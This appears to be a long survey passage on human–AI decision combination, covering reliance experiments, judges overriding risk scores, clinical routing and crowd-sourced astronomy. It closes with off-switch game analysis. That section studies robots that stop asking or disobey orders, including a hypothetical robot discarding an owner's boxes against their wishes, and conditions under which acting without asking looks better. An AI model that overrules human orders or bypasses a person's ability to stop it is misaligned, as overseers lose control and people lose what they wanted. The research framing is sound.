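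Ma and colleagues then gave feedback training to 57 people and compared them with 60 untrained people. Everyone made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and made a final decision. The trained group rejected the AI's correct suggestions less often, which Ma and colleagues call reduced under-reliance. Over-reliance, meaning a wrong final decision after a wrong suggestion, did not change significantly.

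The reduction in under-reliance may come more from practice than from calibration. The feedback session also taught people the task, and their initial predictions were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. The measure of under-reliance counts every wrong final decision after a correct suggestion, so it also falls when people start with better answers. On cases where people initially disagreed with the AI, the trained group was not significantly more accurate. But it followed the more confident partner more often, which suggests that calibration changed how people used the AI.

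The result for over-reliance is also uncertain. The AI was wrong on only five of the 20 cases, so each person had few chances to be misled, and the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

Following the more confident partner increases errors on some cases even when both partners are well calibrated. In 13 of the 20 cases, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, so its confidence was a good guide. In the other seven, its confidence was misleading. The trained group made fewer errors than the untrained group on the 13 cases and more on the seven.

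After training, participants' initial answers were more accurate and their confidence in them was better calibrated. This improvement matters most for a system that weighs human answers, because it would use the initial ones. Ma and colleagues did not test whether such a system could have combined the initial answers with the AI's answers better than the participants did.

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately changing people's confidence so that they accept good advice and reject bad advice. In their experiment, 121 people each read 20 short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI prediction and could change their answer. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's answer when it differed from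 their own.

| Person's initial confidence | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that shaping confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative increase in how often people accept correct advice, from 27.9% to 41.2%, rather than a gain in accuracy. The experiment did not test an intervention to change people's confidence. The projection also assumes that a system would lower people's confidence only when the AI was right, but a system that could identify those cases would not need to influence people at all.

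Lowering people's confidence on every case would lead them to accept about 13 more suggestions per 100 disagreements in which the AI is right, and about 22 more per 100 in which it is wrong. This would help overall only if the AI is right in more than 63% of disagreements and lower confidence causes people to switch.

The experiment also gives a reason to be careful about weighting people's answers by their stated confidence. The researchers wrote each summary in positive, neutral and negative tones without changing the facts, and assigned the versions at random. People were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than the neutral one. Weighting by confidence would therefore favor predictions about companies whose summaries used stronger language.

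### Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, covered 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. It used the human verdict only for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The researchers measured this confidence by running the AI 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

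On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of five or six raters was right 71.3% of the time. The majority vote was therefore right about 30 more times than the AI, which accounts for the rise in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, but other thresholds below 74% also improved accuracy.

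They then tested whether AI help would make the raters better on the uncertain sentences, although the AI was worse at these than people were. Ten groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of the AI's work. Search results with quotations from web pages were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and left it about the same where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

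Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

Another 264 people then rated the 280 uncertain sentences with search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of them, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. A system that still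 used the first round's figure would have underestimated the unaided raters' accuracy by more than seven percentage points.

The approach worked less well on harder and more varied questions. Xu and colleagues selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest and tested 122 of them. The table shows how often people answered correctly on their own and after seeing the model's two most likely answers with short explanations.

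| | Alone | With the model's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Majority vote | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.7% | – |

Low AI confidence was a good reason to ask people about the Gemini sentences, but not about these questions, where people did even worse than the model did when its confidence was low. Whether people are more reliable than the AI below the confidence threshold depends on the task and has to be measured.

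Seeing the model's answers raised individuals' accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the increase was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People also tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Another drawback of showing people the same two suggestions is that it probably made their mistakes more alike. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. It added almost seven points when people worked alone, but only 0.2 points after they had seen the suggestions (the difference between the two figures in the last column). The quotations in the fact-checking study did not have this effect, since voting there still raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%.

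One rule that Xu and colleagues tried used the human majority's answer only when the model's confidence was below both a threshold and the people's own confidence. With people's unaided answers, the rule was right on 41.8% of the 122 questions. That was five more questions than the model got right alone, a difference that could easily be chance. On the tasks of spotting deceptive AI behaviour, the model's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all, so no threshold could have identified the cases that needed a person.

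### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues studied the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them. The procedure uses no confidence ratings or past records.

The ten datasets contain 41,809 choices by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. They cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, product and hotel reviews, and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers used people's unaided answers to simulate the tree with every possible pair of people, then compared its decisions with the recorded decisions of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the data were pooled.

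Four of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations, with 16 versions in total. The tree was clearly better than 11 of these versions, about equal to two and worse than three. The three it did worse than all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time without help.

If everyone's errors are independent, a short formula gives the tree's accuracy. Let p be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right:

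accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. It keeps 44% of the first person's wrong answers, because the AI or the second person makes the same mistake, and overturns 6% of the first person's right answers.

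The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person works only when needed. The tree beats the AI alone when

(p / (1 − p))² > a / (1 − a)

In terms of the log-odds weights from the combination rule, the two people's weights together must exceed the AI's.

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy that people must exceed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |
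| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

The tree therefore runs without an estimate of reliability, but a designer needs a rough estimate to decide whether to use the tree. The AI for the hotel reviews was right 87% of the time, and with people right 51% of the time, the formula puts the tree's accuracy at only 69%. The tree over-trusts these people because it lets someone who is almost guessing settle every disagreement.

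In practice, errors also coincide more often than the formula assumes. When the first person was right and the AI wrong, the second person chose the right answer only 47% of the time, probably because such cases are hard for people too. The table shows the measured rates applied to 1,000 cases. In about 210, the AI was right and the first person wrong, and in about 130, the first person was right and the AI wrong.

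| | Wrong human answers corrected | Right human answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 71 | 26 | 45 |
| Confirmation tree | 149 | 69 | 80 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, right or wrong. The tree corrected twice as many of their errors but also overruled more of their right answers. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, so a hospital that uses people mainly to catch rare AI errors might reasonably prefer advice.

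The tree also takes more human labor than advice. It needed a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for hotel reviews, whereas advice always needed only one. Berger and colleagues did not compare the tree with giving advice to two people.

A simple record of each person's average accuracy would improve the tree. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided those people into thirds by accuracy. When the second person came from the top third, the tree outperformed advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's accuracy, but when the second person came from the bottom third, it did one to three points worse than advice. A clinic could therefore have junior doctors answer first and ask a senior doctor only about disagreements.

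Because the researchers assembled the tree from recordings, none of the people who broke ties knew they were doing it. In a working clinic, the second doctor would know that the first doctor and the AI had disagreed. If the second doctor learned over time that the AI was usually right, or saw which answer was the AI's, they might start to side with it. Their decision would then no longer be independent, as the tree requires.

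### Weighing human answers in real time

Li and colleagues' experiment included a live test of a rule that compares the reliability of each human answer with the AI's. In one of the experiment's three versions, with 90 of the 270 participants, the computer compared the person's stated confidence with the AI's on each of the 40 joint questions. It then adopted the answer given with more confidence and showed the person the result.

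None of the other experiments weighed individual human answers in this way while people worked. Ma and colleagues and Takayanagi and colleagues left the final decision to the participants. The Google DeepMind researchers used only the AI's confidence. Xu and colleagues compared human and AI confidence, but only after collecting the answers. Berger and colleagues simulated their tree.

Even the live rule weighed answers crudely, because it took people's confidence at face value. The AI's confidence was close to calibrated, and people's confidence was drifting towards the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of the questions, so the rule was worth using only if it beat that figure. Li and colleagues compared the rule with two other ways of working, one in which the AI gave advice and one in which it decided alone while people watched. They did not test a version that converted each person's confidence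 into an estimated accuracy, or one that gave each person a fixed weight based on their record. An experiment to measure the value of estimating reliability answer by answer would have to assign people at random to versions like these and fit the estimates to answers from people who were already working with the AI.

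## Field data from courts, clinics, social services and volunteer projects

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answer to every question, but courts often cannot know whether a decision was right. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have caused trouble if released, so a mistaken release can be detected but a mistaken detention cannot.

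Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80, or 15%, later miss court or are rearrested. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 70 of those the judge released and 10 whom the judge detained. Of the 70, 8 missed court or were rearrested. If none of the other 10 would have done so, the algorithm's failure rate would be 8 out of 80, or 10%. If all 10 would have, it would be 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. The court's records are consistent with both rates, so they don't show whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

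### Judges who override a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes. They studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain, and could override the recommendation for any reason. Judges did so in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants recommended for release and releasing 54% of those recommended for detention. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest), so the researchers could measure accuracy by that outcome.

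The method relies on how the court assigns cases. Which judge a defendant gets is close to random among cases from the same shift and period, so all judges face similar defendants. The records of lenient judges therefore show how the people whom strict judges detain would probably have behaved. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They picked a cut-off on the risk score and looked only at defendants at or below it. For each judge, they plotted the share of these defendants released against the misconduct rate among those released.
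2. They extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. This gave the misconduct rate to expect if the algorithm released everyone up to the cut-off. They then repeated this for other cut-offs.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so that judges did not look worse just for being lenient.
4. They corrected the shares of better and worse judges for chance, because the figures for individual judges were imprecise.

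The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the court had released everyone, the rate would have been 14.7%. The algorithm was not hard to beat, since its misconduct rate would still have been 13.8% with a release rate of just over 80%. Yet an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

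The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. The standard error is 6.1 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. The finding that the other 90% did worse is firmer, although it depends on the extended lines. Without them, the records are consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. But at the lower cut-offs at least one judge had usually released everybody, so the lines did not have to extend far. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

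A court would need a lot of data to weight overrides by each judge's record. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who handled about 610 cases each on average, but considered most individual estimates too imprecise to identify the good judges. Still, among 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second half, after a correction for noise. Neither a judge's override rate nor years of experience predicted performance. The performance estimates describe each judge overall, so they do not show which overrides were mistakes.

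The better judges seem to have made good use of private information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the other judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026) calls the evidence on private information suggestive because the sample of judges is small. The grouping was also loose, since it counted a judge as "high-skill" if the judge's estimated chance of beating the algorithm was above 10%.

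All of these judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation, so their decisions were not independent of it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 40%. The influence also varies over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. A model of a judge's habits based on election-season decisions would therefore have been inaccurate a few months later.

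Overrides can also be unfair in ways that an average doesn't show. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, however, a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and judges prevented some of that harm by departing from it.

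The overrides in these studies were real decisions, but the results for an algorithm deciding alone were calculated. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites an earlier simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of risk scores in a real court, which the researchers believed was the first of its kind. Such a trial can measure how a score changes a judge's decisions, but it doesn't directly test an algorithm deciding alone, because the judge still makes the decisions.

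### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what people can do when a tool gives them wrong scores. The county's child-welfare hotline uses a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. Call screeners decide whether to "screen in" a call for investigation by a social worker. For the highest-risk calls, the tool shows a "mandatory" flag, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call. After its launch in August 2016, the tool miscalculated some inputs, often by reading past records as zero, and displayed wrong scores in some cases.

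*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the tool displayed with the scores it should have shown. The study analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

Screeners used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the calls that warranted a mandatory flag, and afterwards they screened in 71%. They screened in 66% of all calls that showed the flag and 57% of those that showed it by mistake, dismissing the other 43% of false flags even though each dismissal needed a supervisor's approval.

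The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls in the first group and 15% of those in the second. For scores that were too high, screeners showed a similar ability to tell the calls apart only in the top range.

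The screeners had information missing from the faulty score, because they had heard the call and could open the records that the tool had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

This is evidence against discounting people by default. The rule for combining a human answer with a model's output assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, and a fault breaks that assumption without warning. A system that had learned during normal months that the score was more reliable than the screeners would have followed the score during the fault, on the calls that the screeners judged more accurately. Nobody tested such a system in Allegheny County, where people made the final decision throughout.

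The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from one recalculated later, when the county might have recorded new facts, such as a different suspected abuser. These facts could explain some of the agreement between screeners and the recalculated score, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think they had little effect. The recalculated score is also only a prediction. Social workers' decisions to open a case are a better test, but they exist only for calls that a screener passed on. No one visited the other families, so this measure misses any calls that screeners wrongly dismissed.

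### Simulated routing in clinics

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system that chooses for each medical image whether to accept a diagnostic model's answer or send the image to clinicians. The researchers tested CoDoC on stored images that clinicians had already read, so it did not affect any patient's care. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the setting as hypothetical.

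CoDoC's only input for each new case is the model's confidence score, so it can work with commercial products that a hospital is not allowed to modify. It learns from past cases with a known outcome, comparing how often the model and the clinicians were right at each level of the score. If clinicians did better at scores between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, it sends images in that range to them. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much a detected illness counts relative to an avoided false alarm. Because some hospitals have only a few dozen known cancers to learn from, CoDoC also smooths the comparison across neighbouring scores so that single cases don't determine where the range begins and ends.

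The table shows some of the simulated results. Each cell gives sensitivity, the share of ill people identified, and then specificity.

| Test | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, sent to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 72.6%, 91.8% |
| UK mammograms, sent to two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, New York | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
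| Tuberculosis X-rays, third product | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, fifth product | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

The second row represents the UK's usual practice, in which two people read every mammogram and a further opinion can settle disagreements. The test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. With CoDoC, false alarms fell from 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women, a reduction of about a fifth (25% in the paper's summary). Human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

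The tuberculosis test used five commercial products. CoDoC improved on three of them but did not significantly improve on the two best, which were clearly more accurate than the radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained a more flexible version of CoDoC on the test cases themselves, which gives it an unfair advantage, and found almost no room for improvement. That limit applies to any method that relies only on the model's confidence. A system that also used information about which X-rays a radiologist tends to get right might still do better.

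CoDoC treats clinicians as equally reliable on all images with the same score, regardless of individual skill. It still improved sensitivity or specificity for each UK reader whose past readings it had not been trained on. Sensitivity rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points and specificity by 0.9.

Missing outcomes affect these figures too. In the UK data, the researchers followed women for 39 months, which gave overlooked cancers time to appear. In the New York data, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy found it within 120 days. If the radiologist overlooked a tumour, a biopsy within that time was unlikely, and without one the woman would count as healthy and the radiologist as right. This may partly explain why readers appear to have caught 96.7% of cancers in New York but only 62.7% in the UK. The New York figure is also based on only about 30 cancers. The tuberculosis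 data don't have the problem of missing outcomes, because all 23,954 people in the study had a laboratory test whatever their X-ray showed.

In the simulation, clinicians had read the images without AI. Dvijotham and colleagues note that many hospitals use AI to assist clinicians, and that prospective studies would be needed to measure how CoDoC performs in those hospitals.

### Volunteers weighted by their skill

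Volunteer astronomy projects have used estimates of each volunteer's skill in actual searches for more than a decade. In Space Warps, volunteers look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. Lenses are rare, and volunteers vary widely in how well they recognise them. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers classified some 430,000 images over eight months.

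The organisers mixed in training images with known answers, some with a simulated lens and some without. From each volunteer's answers to these, the software estimated a confusion matrix with two independent numbers, how often the volunteer recognised a lens and how often they recognised its absence. When the volunteer classified a new image, the software used Bayes' rule to update the probability that it contained a lens. The next volunteer's answer updated that probability again.

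Every image started with a 0.0002 probability of containing a lens. The software dropped an image from the search once its probability fell below 0.0000001 and made it a candidate once its probability passed 0.95. If every volunteer is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image, four answers of "no lens" are enough to drop an image, and six answers of "lens" are enough to make it a candidate. If they are right only 60% of the time, making it a candidate takes 29 answers of "lens". The software gives negative weight to answers from volunteers who are always wrong, which makes those answers as useful as answers from perfect volunteers.

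The search reduced the collection to 3,381 images, and a second stage refined these. Marshall and colleagues expected the final sample to include over 90% of the lenses, based on how volunteers did on the training images. But they had removed simulated lenses that were hard to spot, so the training results may overstate volunteers' skill on faint lenses. The software also assumed that a volunteer was equally good at spotting faint and bright lenses. Volunteers could read each other's opinions in a forum before answering, so their answers were not fully independent.

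Some volunteer projects also use a neural network. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (Wright, Lintott and colleagues, 2017) describes a deployed project that combined volunteers' answers with a network's in near real time to find supernovae in images from the Pan-STARRS1 telescope survey.

The largest such search so far used images from the Euclid space telescope. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) reports that five neural networks scored 68 million objects and selected the 220,000 most promising for Space Warps. There, 6,975 volunteers classified them, and the software weighted their answers by skill. About 30,000 objects went on to 67 experts, who graded 15,072 of them as sure or probable lenses. The volunteers made more than 4.5 million classifications, according to *Euclid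 Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (2026).

In this design, a lens that the networks score too low never reaches a person, which is another case of missing outcomes. The organisers therefore also sent volunteers 50,000 objects chosen at random. A court could not release defendants at random so easily. The volunteers' random sample is still small for such a rare object. If lenses are as common as the final count suggests, it would contain only about 11.

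Before that search, a trial tested whether it helps to estimate each volunteer's skill separately. In *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 769 volunteers graded about 9,000 objects as definite, probable, possible or non-lenses. Most were candidates that researchers had already graded. The trial compared giving each volunteer a four-by-four confusion matrix with treating the whole crowd as one person with a single matrix.

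Individual matrices helped most with definite lenses, the objects astronomers most wanted to find. These lenses reached a confident grade after far fewer answers than with the crowd matrix. For probable and possible lenses, the two approaches did about equally well, and both were slow. For non-lenses, the crowd matrix was already quick, with an average probability of 85% after four answers.

The comparison was retrospective and somewhat favoured the individual matrices, because the researchers estimated each volunteer's skill from the known grades of all the other objects that the volunteer had classified. In a live search, only the training images would have known grades. Even with the extra grades, the median volunteer had only 13 usable answers, which is very few for a matrix with 12 free entries.

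### Estimating skill without known answers

Space Warps could measure skill because its organisers knew the answers to some images. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that needs only several people's answers to the same cases. It works in four steps:

1. Guess the true answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true and calculate each person's confusion matrix.
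3. Use the matrices and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, so that reliable people now count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem each label the same 100 images as "lens" or "no lens". All three agree on 50 images. Cem disagrees with the other two on 22, Ben on 18 and Ana on 10. For simplicity, assume that both answers are equally common and that each person is equally accurate on both.

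| Stage | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cem's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when she disagrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 90% | 82% | 78% | 36% |
| After one recalculation | 89% | 79% | 74% | 45% |
| At the end | 94% | 75% | 70% | 71% |

The majority vote counts Ana as wrong on all ten images where she disagrees with both Ben and Cem. The method uses her answers on those images, with an expected seven correct. It can do this because Ana agrees with Ben on 72 images and with Cem on 68, while Ben and Cem agree with each other on only 60. The best explanation is that Ana is right most often and that Ben and Cem make separate mistakes.

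The method relies on conditional independence, as does the algorithm that Kerrigan and colleagues used without reference answers. If Ben and Cem had both learned from the same faulty guide, they would agree more often and the method would overestimate their accuracy. It also assumes that people are mostly right, because accuracies of 6%, 25% and 30% would explain the same pattern of agreement equally well if every true answer were reversed. Starting from a majority vote makes the method more likely to reach the solution in which people are mostly right.

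Marshall and colleagues also ran a version of Space Warps on this principle, which estimated about 74,000 skill values and 430,000 image probabilities together.

### When the reference answer is an opinion

Dawid and Skene's method doesn't need reference answers. Unreliable ones can be worse than none, because a person who is right when the reference is wrong gets marked down. Suppose a panel of experts provides the reference answers to yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A person who is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, will agree with it on only 86% of cases. Someone who is right 90% of the time but makes exactly the panel's mistakes will agree with it on every case, so a system that weights people by these scores would give more weight to the less accurate person.

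In the trial by Holloway and colleagues, the reference answer was the average grade from about 50 researchers, who often disagreed. For one training image, 40% of the researchers' grades were "probable", 50% "possible" and 10% "not a lens". The feedback gave "possible" as the correct grade, so volunteers who answered "probable" were counted as wrong even though many researchers had chosen the same grade.

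In the trial, one researcher's answer was worth as much as 1.9 volunteers' answers for non-lenses. This figure is based on agreement with researchers, so it could understate the volunteers' skill. To make the comparison fairer, Holloway and colleagues removed each researcher's own grades from the average before measuring that researcher's skill. But researchers with the same training may still make the same mistakes.

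A physical measurement can settle such disputes. If a spectrum shows light from two galaxies at different distances, one behind the other, that is strong evidence for a lens. Holloway and colleagues expect a planned survey to provide such measurements for about 10,000 lenses. These measurements could then replace the researchers' opinions as the reference.

*Galaxy Zoo Supernovae* (2010) describes a trial in which volunteers identified 93% of about 130 supernovae that astronomers had confirmed by their spectra. The volunteers' true detection rate could be lower, because astronomers generally take a spectrum only after someone has picked out an object as promising. The 130 would therefore leave out any supernova that everyone had overlooked.

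## When a wrong estimate overrules a person who was right

Any system that can reject human answers will reject some correct ones, and one of these may be an order to stop. Researchers who study whether people will be able to switch off advanced AI have analysed this error since 2016. Their mathematics is similar to that of deferral, because a machine that lets a person stop it leaves the decision to that person.

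### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a machine that is considering a single action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. The main result rests on these premises:

- The machine's only goal is to do what is best for the person.
- The person knows what the action is worth to them, a number U, but cannot fully spell out their preferences. The machine has only a probability distribution over U.
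- The person is rational, so they allow the action if U is zero or more and stop it otherwise.
- There is one round, and asking costs nothing.

Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth zero. Asking is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, because the person stops every harmful action and no others. Asking is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad, even if the machine is almost certain that the action is good.

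Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They then model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking, compared with the best alternative, is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the machine's best guess)

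The slope is how quickly the chance of permission rises with U. The last term is the machine's expected loss if it were overruled at random. Asking is therefore worth more when the machine is uncertain, and less when the person's answers have little to do with U. If Δ is negative, the machine does better by not asking.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) includes a version in which the person makes the right choice with a fixed probability r, which makes the calculation easier. Suppose a household robot is 80% sure that its owner wants a box of old papers thrown out. Throwing it out is worth 10 if the owner wants it gone and −20 if not, and keeping it is worth 0. Throwing it out without asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking is worth 8r − 4(1 − r), so it is the better option if r is above two-thirds. The table also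 shows a robot that is 98% sure.

| Chance that the owner answers correctly | Gain from asking, robot 80% sure | Gain from asking, robot 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| 90% | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −2.7 |
| 60% | −0.8 | −3.7 |

If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, asking beats acting when

r / (1 − r) > p / (1 − p) × (benefit if good / harm if bad)

This is the comparison of odds from the combination rule, with the stakes added.

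Now suppose the owner is right 95% of the time, but the robot estimates 60% after a few muddled conversations. It stops asking and throws the boxes out. Out of 100 such boxes, the owner loses all 20 that they wanted to keep. If the robot had asked and obeyed, the owner would have lost one of those by mistake and kept four that they wanted gone. Asking without obeying would not help, and this robot would not obey. At its estimate of 60%, the order "keep it" lowers the probability that the owner wants the box gone only from 80% to 73%, so throwing it out still has a positive expected value.

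### Obeying orders or inferring what the person wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of robot that receive a series of orders. An obedient robot carries out each order. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the possible actions, such as price or speed, and takes the action that scores best by that estimate.

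With a correct model and the best possible estimates, a robot that infers what a person wants provably does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and better if the person sometimes errs. The obedient robot carries out every mistaken order, while the inferring robot can compare an order with earlier ones. If someone has ordered decaf on 40 evenings and then presses the button next to it, the inferring robot can still make decaf. The more often a person errs, the more inference can eventually help, but the robot also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier.

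A wrong model can reverse the result. In simulations, inferring robots disobeyed too often when their models lacked some of the features that mattered to the person, and they could do worse than obedient robots. For example, a shopping assistant might model price and taste but not allergies. If its owner keeps rejecting cheap, popular snacks because they contain nuts, the assistant can't represent that reason, so it treats the rejections as errors and buys the snacks anyway. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, and they still outperformed blindly obedient ones.

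The robot may also misjudge how error-prone the person is. This can change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot, which combines the orders with prior beliefs. It does not change the actions of a simpler robot that picks the preferences under which the orders are most likely, because the misjudgment rescales all its estimates without changing how it ranks actions.

Milli and colleagues use another property of the simpler robot to detect missing features. If its model is adequate, it should follow almost any order that it considers in isolation. They have the robot obey for the first ten rounds and check how many of those orders it would have followed by its own judgment. If it would have refused too many, it keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, this did better than having the robot rely on its inferences from the start. They recommend that robots err on the side of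 obedience until the models improve.

These results concern preferences, on which the person is the authority. A doctor doesn't have the same authority on whether a patient has pneumonia, so a system with good outcome data has better grounds for overruling the doctor. But it can still make the shopping assistant's mistake if the doctor's answer reflects information that only the doctor has.

### How easily the incentive to ask disappears

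Even a very small chance of human error can make it better for an assistant to act without asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel that is worth between −10 and 90 to the user, with all values equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable user first has an expected value of 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, booking without asking is better. Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. Making the machine uncertain about preferences was supposed to spare designers from specifying them correctly, but now designers have to get the machine's prior beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

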